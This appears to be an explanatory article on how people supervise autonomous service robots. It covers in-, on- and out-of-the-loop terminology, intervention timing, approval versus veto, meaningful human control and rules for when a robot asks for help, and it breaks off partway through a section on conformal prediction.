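# Human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous service robots

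## Service robots and the human's place in the loop

A service robot is a robot that does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial manufacturing. Delivery robots carry meals and parcels along pavements, hospital robots take medicines and linen from ward to ward, security robots patrol car parks, and cleaning robots scrub the floors of airports and shops. The most common home robots vacuum carpets and mow lawns. All of these robots choose their own movements from moment to moment. A human supervisor may watch, help or stop them, often from another building and sometimes from another country. How much the supervisor can do about a mistake varies a great deal, and engineers, soldiers and lawyers describe this by saying that a human is in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop.

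### What counts as a service robot

The usual reference for defining service robots is ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2021 edition, still current in May 2026, defines a service robot as one that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment", in personal or professional use (ISO, 2021). A draft revision keeps the definition and lists inspection, surveillance, handling of items and cleaning among the professional tasks (ISO, 2025).

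The same vocabulary requires a robot to have some degree of autonomy, meaning that it can perform its tasks from its own sensing without human intervention. *Definition Service Robots 2026*, by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, explains that a mechanical arm that a person steers throughout is therefore a "robotic device". It adds that "autonomous robot" is strictly a redundant phrase. The federation also distinguishes professional service robots, which need a trained operator, from consumer robots, which anybody can set up and run safely without training.

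The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales at almost 250,000 professional service robots and almost 34.2 million consumer ones. These totals come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the real numbers are higher. They also include some robots that carry goods inside factories, because ISO dropped its exclusion of industrial automation in 2021. Even with these caveats, consumer sales are so much larger that most new service robots go to owners with no training in supervising them.

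Robotaxis are not usually classed as service robots. ISO's draft lists the transport of persons as a professional task, but the International Federation of Robotics leaves self-driving passenger vehicles to the car industry, while noting that delivery robots in public traffic face similar difficulties. Robotaxis are therefore useful as evidence on remote help, although a two-tonne car at road speed is a different hazard from a delivery robot at walking pace.

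### Supervisory control and the origin of the loop terms

The loop is a control loop, in which a controller repeatedly measures a machine's state, compares it with the desired state and makes a correction. When a person steers a robot by hand, their eyes and hands are part of the loop, and it breaks if they let go.

In the 1960s Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how people control a remote machine when signals arrive late. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and come back. People operating a remote arm with that kind of delay tended to move it a little, stop, and wait to see the result. Sheridan and Ferrell proposed giving the distant machine a goal and letting a computer on the spot make the fast corrections, an arrangement they called supervisory control. The machine runs an inner loop many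 times a second, while the person runs an outer loop that may repeat only once in several minutes.

Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. An intervention is anything the supervisor does to change what the robot does. For a delivery robot, the five tasks might be choosing the day's round, entering the addresses and speed limits, watching the trip, taking over at a blocked pavement, and correcting the map afterwards so that the robot avoids the blockage the next day. The loop terms tend to hide how much of this work happens before or after the robot moves, because they describe only the moment of action.

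Military writers gave the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" their present form. By 2009 the US Air Force expected people to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would monitor aircraft as the aircraft carried out certain decisions. It treated "man on the loop" as another name for supervisory control. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out three classes of weapon. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself under an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

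People draw the borders between these categories in different places. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. Human Rights Watch calls a weapon "fully autonomous" only if nobody is on the loop or the supervision "is so limited" that it makes no difference. A weapon with an alert operator and a working override is therefore autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but not fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) compares the two vocabularies.

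The Pentagon's critics and defenders have also argued about the phrase "human in the loop." Before the 2023 revision of the department's policy, CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the policy neither used the phrase nor required a human in the loop. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

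The terms are used even more loosely outside weapons. In machine learning, "human in the loop" often means that people label examples or correct a model's answers during training. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators describe someone as "out of the loop" when they are at the controls but have lost track of what the automation is doing. ISO's draft vocabulary has no loop terms. So a buyer or regulator can learn very little about a particular robot from the phrase alone.

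### Three questions that settle the position

For a specific action, such as a robot crossing a road, the human's place in the loop depends on who starts the action, who can stop it, and whether that person can notice a problem and act in time.

A person is in the loop if the robot waits for that person to command or approve an action before taking it. A person is on the loop if the robot acts on its own while the person watches and can stop or correct it in time. People are out of the loop if no one is in a position to notice and change the action before it takes effect. Finer scales of automation exist, but these three positions are enough to tell who could have prevented a given mistake.

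A robot that announces it will cross in five seconds unless the supervisor objects is close to the border between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control. The announcement may feel like a request for permission, but the robot goes if the supervisor says nothing, so the robot starts the action and the supervisor is at best on the loop. If the supervisor is looking at another screen during those five seconds, no one is on the loop.

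The question about time is the one that organisations find easiest to skip, since a stop button is visible on a product sheet and an adequate margin is not. The US Department of Defense builds it into its definition of a supervised weapon: operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". For a robot the condition is roughly

time for the picture to arrive + time to notice + time to decide and press + time for the command to arrive + time for the robot to halt < time left before harm.

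A supervisor may have too little time to stop a robot, as some invented but plausible numbers show. A pavement robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, towards a kerb 3 metres away that its sensors have missed. It will reach the kerb in 2 seconds. The picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the supervisor, who needs 1 second to notice the kerb and 0.6 seconds to press stop, and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to return. The robot therefore reaches the kerb before its brakes begin to work, and it needs a further half second to halt. It goes over the edge even though the supervisor is competent and attentive and the stop button works. The supervisor was out of the loop for that action, but may be comfortably on the loop, with the same equipment, for a robot that has turned into the wrong street and will take four minutes to reach the wrong door.

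Being in the loop gives a supervisor authority, but whether that authority does any good depends on what they can see and how long they have to look. A supervisor who must approve each crossing a robot makes, but sees only a blurred still picture while other robots wait in a queue, is formally in the loop and contributes almost nothing. The US Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured lethal autonomous robots, warned, in a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, that oversight would not work if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

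### Monitoring, assistance and driving from a distance

Operating companies, which run the robots and employ or hire the supervisors, often describe their arrangements with a second set of terms, based on what passes over the connection. These terms do not correspond to particular loop positions.

In remote monitoring, a distant person receives pictures, locations and alarms while the robot moves itself. That person is on the loop if they have a stop button and enough time to use it. A person who cannot intervene is out of the loop, even if they can see everything.

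In remote assistance, a distant person gives the robot information or advice, but the robot still controls its own motion. For example, a delivery robot stops in front of an object that its software cannot classify. The supervisor looks at the camera image, marks the object as an empty cardboard box and suggests passing on the left. The robot then plans the path, chooses the speed and brakes if a child runs out.

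Remote driving, or teleoperation, is direct control of a robot's motion by a distant person. ISO gives bomb disposal, underwater inspection and surgery as examples. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots in 2025, and the International Federation of Robotics reports that most current uses of humanoids remain specialised and often require teleoperation. A video of a humanoid folding laundry is therefore weak evidence of autonomy unless the maker states whether a person was controlling the arms.

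The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving matters because the two fail differently. A bad connection during remote assistance delays an answer while the robot stands still or continues under its own control, whereas during remote driving it delays the steering. The two can overlap. ISO's draft describes a "semi-autonomous mode" in which a person's input and the robot's program determine the motion together, and either may override the other. The person may take over the steering, or the program may prevent the robot from driving into an obstacle.

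### Five arrangements sorted

The three questions give the following results for five common cases.

| Arrangement | Who starts the action? | Who can stop it? | Can that person notice and act in time? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person drives the robot by joystick | The driver | The driver | Usually, while the connection is good | In the loop |
| The robot waits for approval before crossing a road | The supervisor | The supervisor, by withholding approval | Yes, if the view of the road is adequate | In the loop for the decision to cross |
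| A person with a stop button watches the robot | The robot | The supervisor | Only with attention and enough margin | On the loop |
| The robot calls only when stuck | The robot | Nobody between calls | No | Out of the loop between calls |
| A vacuum cleaner works at home | Owner or timer starts the run; the robot starts each movement | Anyone at home | Seldom | Mostly out of the loop |

ISO classes a machine that can do nothing without a joystick as a robotic device rather than a robot. The International Federation of Robotics nevertheless counts such devices in some categories, including security and search and rescue, partly because the law sometimes prohibits autonomy there. But a delivery robot that a supervisor drives around a skip for thirty seconds remains a service robot, and the supervisor moves into the loop only for that time.

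At the road crossing, the difficulty comes after the approval. The supervisor approves because the road is clear, but a car turns in from a side street when the robot is halfway over. If the supervisor is still watching and can do something useful, they are now on the loop. If they have moved on to the next request, they are out of it. Stopping the robot may not help, since halting in the middle of a lane replaces one danger with another. ISO's terms would not show any of this, because its modes describe the machine's control state and leave open what the person is doing. Its draft accordingly gives a service robot waiting for a command as an example of autonomous mode.

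A person's place in the loop depends on which action is being described, as a robot vacuum cleaner shows. The owner who presses the button is in the loop for the decision to clean, but nobody approves the turns the robot makes under the sofa. An owner who stays in the room and watches is on the loop. One who set a timer and went to work is out of the loop, even with an app that can stop the machine, unless something prompts them to look. Leaving a light, slow robot unwatched is reasonable. The worst likely results are a chewed cable or a mess smeared on the carpet, and most people accept that risk in exchange for not having to watch.

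### Why on-request help is different

With on-request help, nobody watches the robot continuously, and a person responds only when it asks. The supervisor is often in the loop during a call, since the robot waits for an answer, but between calls the robot's software determines whether any human will look at all. This arrangement deserves more attention because companies can easily present it as full human supervision.

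A robot can request help with problems its software detects, such as a blocked path, a wheel that will not turn or a lost position, but not with errors that the software registers as normal operation. For example, it may classify wet concrete as dry pavement and drive into it, or follow a cycle lane that its map marks as a footpath. Because the robot sends no request in these cases, even an excellent supervisor who answers within three seconds does not learn of the error.

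Suppose a robot detects a share *d* of its errors, and a watching person catches a share *w* of the rest in time. The share of errors that goes unnoticed is 1 − *d* with on-request help and (1 − *d*)(1 − *w*) with a person on the loop. If a robot makes 100 errors and detects 90, on-request help leaves 10 unnoticed, and a watcher who catches half of those reduces the number to 5. Better training for the people who answer calls improves only the handling of the 90 errors that the robot detects.

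The same formula contains the best argument for on-request help. If *w* is close to zero, because the watcher is bored or has too many robots on the screen, continuous watching costs a salary and adds very little. The money may then be better spent on raising *d*, for instance through a second, independent detector that alerts a supervisor when the robot's position and its camera picture disagree. With such a detector, a machine still determines when a person looks, and it will miss some kinds of errors too. On-request help is sensible where undetected errors do little harm, as with a slow robot that carries trays along a hospital corridor full of staff. It is harder to justify where a single undetected error can put a robot in front of a car.

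Passers-by fill part of the gap in supervision. Someone who sees a robot in wet concrete may call the number on its side. The company may also find the error in its recordings the next morning, which helps with the next trip but comes too late to count as supervision of the recorded one.

### One robot, several positions

A person is in, on or out of the loop for a particular action, so a single robot can have people in several positions within the same minute. When a delivery robot brakes for a dog in a fraction of a second, every human is out of the loop, which is better than having the robot wait for a person. As it travels along the pavement, a supervisor who watches its progress and can stop it is on the loop. At the main road it waits for a person's approval, and at the door the customer enters a code to open the lid. Each of these people is in the loop for that one action.

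In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, then the US Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, argued that pilots should come "out of the loop" and be "on the loop" instead, while a human would remain in charge of decisions on airstrikes. These three positions are compatible if each refers to a different action rather than to the aircraft as a whole. The pilot stops flying each aircraft by hand, supervises a group of them as they fly themselves, and still decides on every strike.

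A supervisor's place in the loop can also change with circumstances. If the connection drops while a robot is moving, a supervisor who was on the loop is now out of it, regardless of the role described in the company's manual. Designers therefore provide a safe stop, the state a robot enters by itself when it cannot continue or loses its connection. To check a claim that a robot is "under human supervision", a reader needs to know at least which of the robot's actions the claim covers and what happens to each of them when the person is busy or the link is down.

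## Which decisions need a person

A delivery robot makes thousands of small choices on a single trip, too many for any company to pay a person to approve. Designers have to choose which few a person should make. They also have to decide which part of each decision the person handles, because people and robots usually share the work. The robot may gather the facts for a supervisor to decide on, or plan its own route to a destination the supervisor has set.

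### Four stages of a decision

Engineers often describe how people and robots share decisions with a model from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). It divides a task into four stages: sensing, analysis, decision and action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

At a kerb, a delivery robot's cameras and radar collect signals from the road (sensing). Its software identifies a van and estimates when it will arrive (analysis). The software or a person then chooses whether to go or wait (decision), and the motors turn the wheels (action). A company that has a supervisor approve each crossing has automated every stage except the decision. The software's mistakes can still mislead the supervisor. If the analysis misses a motorcycle and the screen shows only the objects the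 software detected, the supervisor will approve a crossing into the motorcycle's path. Showing the raw camera picture gives the supervisor a chance to catch the error, but each crossing then takes longer.

Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to judge any split of work between people and machines first by its effect on people: their workload, their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), their complacency and their loss of skill. Designers would then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Those consequences should probably be considered earlier for a robot that moves among strangers who never agreed to take part.

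### Approval and veto

The degrees of automation come from an older scale by Sheridan, which Dekker and Woods reproduce in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). Its ten levels run from a machine that offers no help to one that ignores its supervisor. At level five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At level six, it carries out the suggestion unless the supervisor vetoes it within a limited time.

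Approval and veto are adjacent levels on the scale, but if the supervisor does not respond, the robot waits under approval and proceeds under veto. A designer choosing between them can therefore ask whether it would be worse for the robot to wait or to act without a response.

Aviation researchers call approval "management by consent" and the veto "management by exception", and pilots have used both for decades. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred approval, mostly because it left them in control. They leaned more towards a veto when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little. A supervisor with several robots waiting is often busy and short of time, and so will tend to favour a veto even when the stakes do not justify it.

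Approval also protects less than the pilots' preference suggests. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. In each descent, either an instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out in the wrong way. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss the second kind when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A robot supervisor who approves "go round the obstacle" may likewise not realize that the planned path runs through a flower bed.

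A different weakness of a veto is that it can be hard to know when to use it. Dekker and Woods found this when they gave four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher an imaginary future in which aircraft chose their own routes and controllers stepped in only for exceptions. In the scenario, one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after announcing a climb. The controllers considered taking charge of all the incoming traffic, taking charge of only the leading aircraft, or just issuing a warning. They did not agree on any of these, and one finally asked whether they had to do anything at all. Stepping in early was hard to justify because nobody yet knew which aircraft the problem would affect, but waiting left too little time to solve it.

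The group was very small and worked from still radar pictures without a clock, so we cannot estimate a failure rate from the study. But robot supervisors face the same dilemma. If they stop a robot at the first odd movement, they delay the service and never learn whether the stop was necessary, but if they wait to be sure, they may be too late to prevent an accident. According to Dekker and Woods, an automatic alarm does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to set its threshold, and it will typically go off too early or too late.

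### The time condition

A veto is real only if the supervisor can stop the robot before the harm arrives. It helps to turn the delays into a distance, which designers can measure on a pavement. If *v* is the robot's speed, *L* the round-trip signal delay, *R* the person's time to notice and react, and *a* the braking deceleration, then

stopping distance = *v*(*L* + *R*) + *v*²/2*a*.

Dilly, a grocery delivery robot in Seoul's Gangnam district, has a top speed of 15 km/h, or about 4.2 metres per second, according to *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026). If we assume a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds and a human reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the robot travels about 7.5 metres before it begins to brake. (A later section gives measured delays.) At a moderate deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 4.3 metres to stop, for a total of nearly 12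 metres.

If a child steps out of a doorway 6 metres ahead, the robot reaches the child before it receives the supervisor's command. Eliminating network delay would not prevent this, because the robot travels more than 6 metres before the supervisor can react. An onboard system that reacts in 0.2 seconds stops the robot in 5.2 metres, 0.8 metres short of the child. Collision avoidance at this speed therefore has to be automatic.

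South Korea's safety standard limits outdoor robots heavier than 100 kilograms to 10 km/h, which reduces the distance travelled before braking to 5 metres. The limit does not apply to the latest Dilly, which weighs less than 100 kilograms.

The 1.5 seconds also applies only if the supervisor is looking. Ko reports the operating company's statement that 99 percent of Dilly's deliveries have gone ahead without human intervention, and that the average run takes 25 minutes. At those rates, someone watching one robot continuously would see about 42 hours of deliveries for each one that involved an intervention.

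Designers can give supervisors more time to intervene by having the robot announce its actions early. If a robot displays "entering the car park in 20 seconds", a supervisor can check the entrance and object. This works only for actions that the software plans in advance, so it doesn't help when a child unexpectedly appears in a doorway.

### Reversibility, severity and authority

The time condition rules people out of some decisions but doesn't show which of the rest deserve a person's attention. Three more tests help: whether anyone can undo the act, how bad the worst plausible outcome is, and whether the choice needs authority over other people. The third test differs from the others because better software cannot give a robot that authority. A robot might judge more accurately than a nurse which of two people should use a lift first, but the hospital has given that decision to the nurse.

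| Action | Time for a person to act? | Can anyone undo it? | Worst plausible outcome | Authority over people? | Sensible division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | Yes at the kerb, seldom halfway over | Only before the robot sets off | A serious crash, perhaps as a driver swerves | Little, beyond traffic rules | Software crosses at places chosen in advance; a person helps with doubtful cases |
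| Entering a lift with a patient inside | Yes, because the robot can wait | Until the doors close | A delayed emergency or a dislodged drip | Yes | Robot waits unless staff at the lift let it in |
| Handling a hot pan | Before the grip, but not during a spill | No, once the oil is out | Severe burns or a fire | Little | A person approves the plan; software controls the movement |
| Reporting a person to the police | Usually | Only in part | Wrongful arrest or violence | Yes | A person decides |

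At the lift, the robot's supervisor should be a member of staff standing there, who knows whether the porter is hurrying to an operating theatre. A remote employee of the robot's operating company may see the patient on camera but cannot know this. If no member of staff is there, the robot can wait a few minutes for the next lift. Its bumpers and distance sensors must still work without human input, since a drip line can catch on a moving robot faster than anybody can press a button.

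When a robot has to move a hot pan, a person's judgement is most useful before the robot moves. *Human-Supervised Semi-Autonomous Mobile Manipulators for Safely and Efficiently Executing Machine Tending Tasks* (Al-Hussaini, Thakar and colleagues, 2020) describes a mobile robot arm for small factories that plans a movement and shows the person a simulation of it. The person can authorise the plan, give the planner more information or, if the robot's model of the workspace is too uncertain, control the arm remotely. In preliminary trials, non-experts quickly learned to use it. The same arrangement would suit a kitchen, but a stop button should probably make the arm put the pan down on the nearest clear surface, because freezing the arm could leave a pan of boiling oil hanging over the floor.

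A person should decide whether to report someone to the police. The report accuses someone, and although a company can withdraw a mistaken one, it cannot undo the officers' visit or anything that happened during it. There is also nearly always time for a human to look at the picture first. Dividing the task by stage keeps most of the speed of automation. For example, the robot can detect a person climbing a fence and automatically alert a guard, who decides whether to call the police. An automatic call about smoke is easier to justify, because it accuses nobody and a minute's delay may lead to deaths.

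### Road crossings without a watcher

Road crossings show how a company can shift a decision from people to machines as it gains confidence. Starship Technologies, founded in 2014, operates more than 3,000 small delivery robots in eight countries. During its early work in San Francisco, people monitored the robots remotely and could take control, according to *Autonomous Starship Robot Makes First Delivery in San Francisco* (Transport Topics). A 2017 report carried by Michigan Public also described a human operator who was always monitoring and looked through the cameras when a robot called for help.

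Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the company's robots made more than 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision". Another company page, *Robots rolling around the community*, promises that a human is always available if a robot needs one. The two statements are consistent if "active" supervision means continuous watching, in which case people now help with crossings only on request.

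Starship has a clear economic motive not to have a person supervise every crossing. If a person spent 15 seconds on each of the 125,000 daily crossings the company reports, the work would take about 520 hours a day, or 65 eight-hour shifts. Starship also reports about 200 million crossings and 10 million deliveries in total, or roughly 20 crossings per delivery, so each delivery would take about five minutes of a person's time.

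Waiting for a supervisor's approval can also make crossing a road less safe. Starship Technologies' *Robots and road users* (2022) gives the range at which the robots detect moving objects as up to 90 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 6.5 seconds, and a robot moving at walking pace, 1.5 metres per second, needs 4.7 seconds to cross a road 7 metres wide. That leaves 1.8 seconds, which the distant supervisor in the Dilly example would use up seeing the road and responding. The approval would therefore arrive at the last moment the robot could start crossing and still clear the road before the car arrived. The robot can guard against this by checking the road again after the approval, but then its software is making the final decision anyway.

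At 80 km/h the car covers the 90 metres in about 4 seconds and arrives while the robot is still on the road. Choosing where the robot crosses therefore matters at least as much as choosing when. Starship maps the permitted crossing points before it starts work in an area, and its rule for when to cross is "If in doubt, the robot will not cross", according to *How do Starship robots cross roads?*. People still make part of the decision, but they make it in advance. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Data & Society's study of AI software agents in a biology laboratory, calls this steering, where a user sets the task, limits and permissions before the agent starts. Steering works less well when something new happens, such as roadworks diverting fast traffic past a quiet crossing overnight.

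Waiting can cause harm, contrary to what the rule assumes. The University of Pittsburgh paused a trial of Starship's robots after a student in a wheelchair reported that one had trapped her on a kerb ramp. The robots apparently waited on the ramp for a chance to cross, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*. Requiring human approval at each kerb would have kept them there longer.

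Starship's count of crossings shows that software can make this decision on a large scale. But the announcement gives no rate of collisions or near misses, so it does not show whether the robots cross more safely than they did with people watching.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a robot can be under human control even when nobody watches it cross a road. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate over autonomous weapons that humans rather than computers remain in control of decisions to use force, and morally responsible for them. Governments and campaigners liked the phrase but had no detailed account of what it required. The paper proposes two necessary conditions.

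The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, including when circumstances change. They describe image software that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. A robot that stops for pedestrians because they are tall, upright shapes has the same fault. It could behave well for months and then fail to stop for someone who has fallen over.

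The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who both can understand its capabilities and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. In the philosophers' military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same problem can arise in a delivery company. Its engineers know that the cameras work badly in low sun and assume the supervisors will handle it. The supervisors accept that duty, but nobody has told them about the cameras' weakness. Tracing then fails even though a supervisor is on shift with a working stop button.

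On this account, a careful engineer who is nowhere near the robot may add a great deal of control, while a person in the loop who presses a button whenever a light comes on adds little. Changes to the surroundings can also add control. The philosophers suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and a map of permitted crossings serves a similar purpose for a delivery robot. They also expect the standard to vary with the setting, so a healthcare robot should respond more readily to a person's distress than a robot in a shop. In the hospital lift, then, avoiding a collision is not enough if the patient panics at the sight of the machine.

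Critics can fairly ask whose reasons the robot should track. The pharmacy wants its medicines upstairs, the patient wants to be left alone, and the operating company wants the robot back by noon. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account before designers use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, and that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends. They define the necessary degree of responsiveness only as "a reasonable threshold", without giving a number that a test engineer could use.

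Another objection is that accountability comes too late for the person the robot hits. Some writers on weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing concerns prevention as well as blame, because it requires people who are able and motivated to act before harm occurs. That reply is convincing for road crossings, which are similar enough that an engineer can improve thousands of them by correcting a map. It is weaker for a report to the police, because no designer could have known whether a man by a fence was a burglar or a tenant who had lost his keys.

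### The cost of asking too often

Many engineers would object to having a robot ask for approval whenever the stakes look high. Each request takes time, and the robot may be in somebody's way while it waits. People who are asked repeatedly also learn to say yes.

The best recent figures on this habit come from programming. Anthropic, an AI company, makes a coding assistant that asks its user to approve commands before it runs them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of the habit, since most of the commands are probably safe. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

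Anthropic published these results to explain why it was changing its default to fewer approval requests, and the testers had no work of their own at risk. A supervisor who can see a child near a robot would presumably take more care. A decline of that size within a single session is still a serious warning for any company that plans to treat approvals as a safety measure. At 20 crossings per delivery, a supervisor who had to approve every crossing would exceed 50 requests during the third delivery.

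People seem to engage more when they are asked about a whole plan than about each step. The same coding users rejected 39 percent of the assistant's proposed plans but 3 percent of its individual commands. This suggests that a supervisor would give more thought to one proposed route with an unfamiliar junction marked on it than to twenty separate questions about kerbs. It does not show that people spot hazards better in a plan, because some of the rejections must reflect taste rather than danger.

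The objection applies most strongly to frequent, routine approvals, such as those for road crossings. It barely applies to human approval of a police report, because a robot that asks for this twice a month causes almost no delay and doesn't get anyone into the habit of agreeing. For decisions between these extremes, a designer has to weigh the disruption of interrupting a person against the harm of a mistake, and build that comparison into the robot's rule for asking.

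## How a robot decides to ask for help

The hard part of deciding when to ask for help is estimating, from the robot's own sensors and software, how likely it is to fail. Once the robot has that estimate, weighing an interruption against the harm of a mistake is simple arithmetic.

### From measurement to request

Suppose a delivery robot meets a row of fallen bicycles on a narrow pavement. It measures its position, its wheel speeds, the distance to nearby objects and its progress along the route. Its software uses these measurements to estimate whether the robot is in trouble. The estimate may be as simple as "no movement for 12 seconds" or as detailed as a probability that the delivery will fail. When it passes a threshold, the robot sends a supervisor its location, a camera picture, its goal and a list of what it has already tried.

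Many robots try to fix a problem themselves before they ask for help. Sankaran, Pitzer and Osentoski, in *Failure Recovery with Shared Autonomy*, tested this approach on a household robot around 2011. Their software kept a running failure rate for each step of a task. When a step with a low failure rate went wrong, the robot restored the conditions for that step or went back to an earlier one. When a step with a high rate went wrong, it called an expert at once. In 150 attempts to pick up and move an object, the software recovered from 39 failures and people stepped in 6 times. In 100 attempts to fetch a drink from a refrigerator, it recovered from 46 failures and people stepped in 9 times. The researchers assumed that the robot would notice each failure.

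### The cost of a call

Let *p* be the chance that the robot fails if it carries on alone, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *e* be the share of those failures that help prevents, *c* the cost of the supervisor's time and *d* the cost of the delay. Carrying on costs *pL* on average. Asking costs *c* + *d*, plus *p*(1 − *e*)*L* for the failures that help doesn't prevent. Asking is therefore cheaper when

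*p* · *L* · *e* > *c* + *d*.

For the robot at the bicycles, suppose a failed delivery costs $40, for the refund and a van trip to collect the robot, and help prevents 90 percent of failures (*e* = 0.9). A minute of a supervisor's time costs $0.40 and the delay another $0.40. The threshold is then 0.80 / (40 × 0.9), or about 2.2 percent. At that threshold, only one call in 45 concerns a delivery that would have failed. A supervisor who gets many such calls may think the robot asks for help too often, even though it is following the cheapest rule, and may stop looking carefully (a later section covers alert fatigue). Careless answers lower *e*, and at *e* = 0.5 the threshold rises to 4 percent.

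The threshold also depends on how busy the supervisors are. If a queue raises the cost of delay to $2, the robot should call for help only above 6.7 percent. Delay can also harm other people. In Pittsburgh, a waiting robot blocked a kerb ramp that a wheelchair user needed. The value of *d* should include such harm even though the company doesn't pay for it.

With a $5,000 injury and the other figures from the first example, the threshold drops to about one in 5,600. Probably no robot can estimate its own chance of failure that precisely, so for dangerous actions designers do better to decide in advance that the robot always asks or never tries. The rule also works poorly for a security robot's intruder alarm, because the loss depends on what guards and police do next.

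*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) works out thresholds in a similar way for robots that take written instructions. The robot can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and the operator sets a penalty for each mistake. In the paper's main example, the penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot acts when it is more than about 95 percent sure that the instruction is clear, refuses below 40 percent and asks in between. Derner points out that the penalties are preferences rather than estimates, so two hospitals could reasonably choose different ones.

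In tests with three small language models on household instructions, this method had an average penalty of 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods, and it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. When Derner applied it unchanged to new settings, its penalty was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, though never significantly higher. The tests covered only the decisions and did not involve moving a robot.

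### Fixed thresholds and uncertainty estimates

The simplest trigger for a help request compares one or two measurements with fixed thresholds. An engineer can test it in an afternoon, and a supervisor can understand at once why the robot asked for help. But a rule based on lack of movement can't distinguish a robot that has waited 12 seconds for a lift from one with its wheel in a drain, and it can't fire until the robot has already stopped.

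An uncertainty estimate can give earlier warning. One common method runs the robot's software several times on the same situation and measures how much the proposed movements differ. But they may differ for harmless reasons. If half steer left of a bin and half steer right, the average disagreement is large even though either route would work. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure whether the movements fall into a few distinct groups or scatter widely, and count only scatter as uncertainty.

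Repeated sampling is also too coarse for a low threshold. Ten samples can't show a failure chance between 0 and 10 percent, and the robot at the bicycles needs to tell 1 percent from 5. The samples often all agree, and then the vote can't show degrees of uncertainty. In two of the six model configurations that Derner tested, a robot relying on the vote alone never carried out a clear instruction. Combining the vote with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem.

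The cost rule requires calibrated probabilities. For example, about one in ten actions given a 10 percent chance of failure should fail. A language model's raw confidence is rarely calibrated.

### Conformal prediction and what it guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns scores, even badly calibrated ones, into a short list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 85 percent. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

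In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option.

Calibration comes before the robot starts work:

1. The developers collect 400 situations like those the robot will meet, and a person labels the right option in each.
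2. For each situation they calculate 1 minus the score that the model gave the right option. A large result means that the model gave the right answer little support.
3. They sort the 400 results. For a target of 85 percent, they take the 341st smallest and call it *q*.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − *q*. If one option is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

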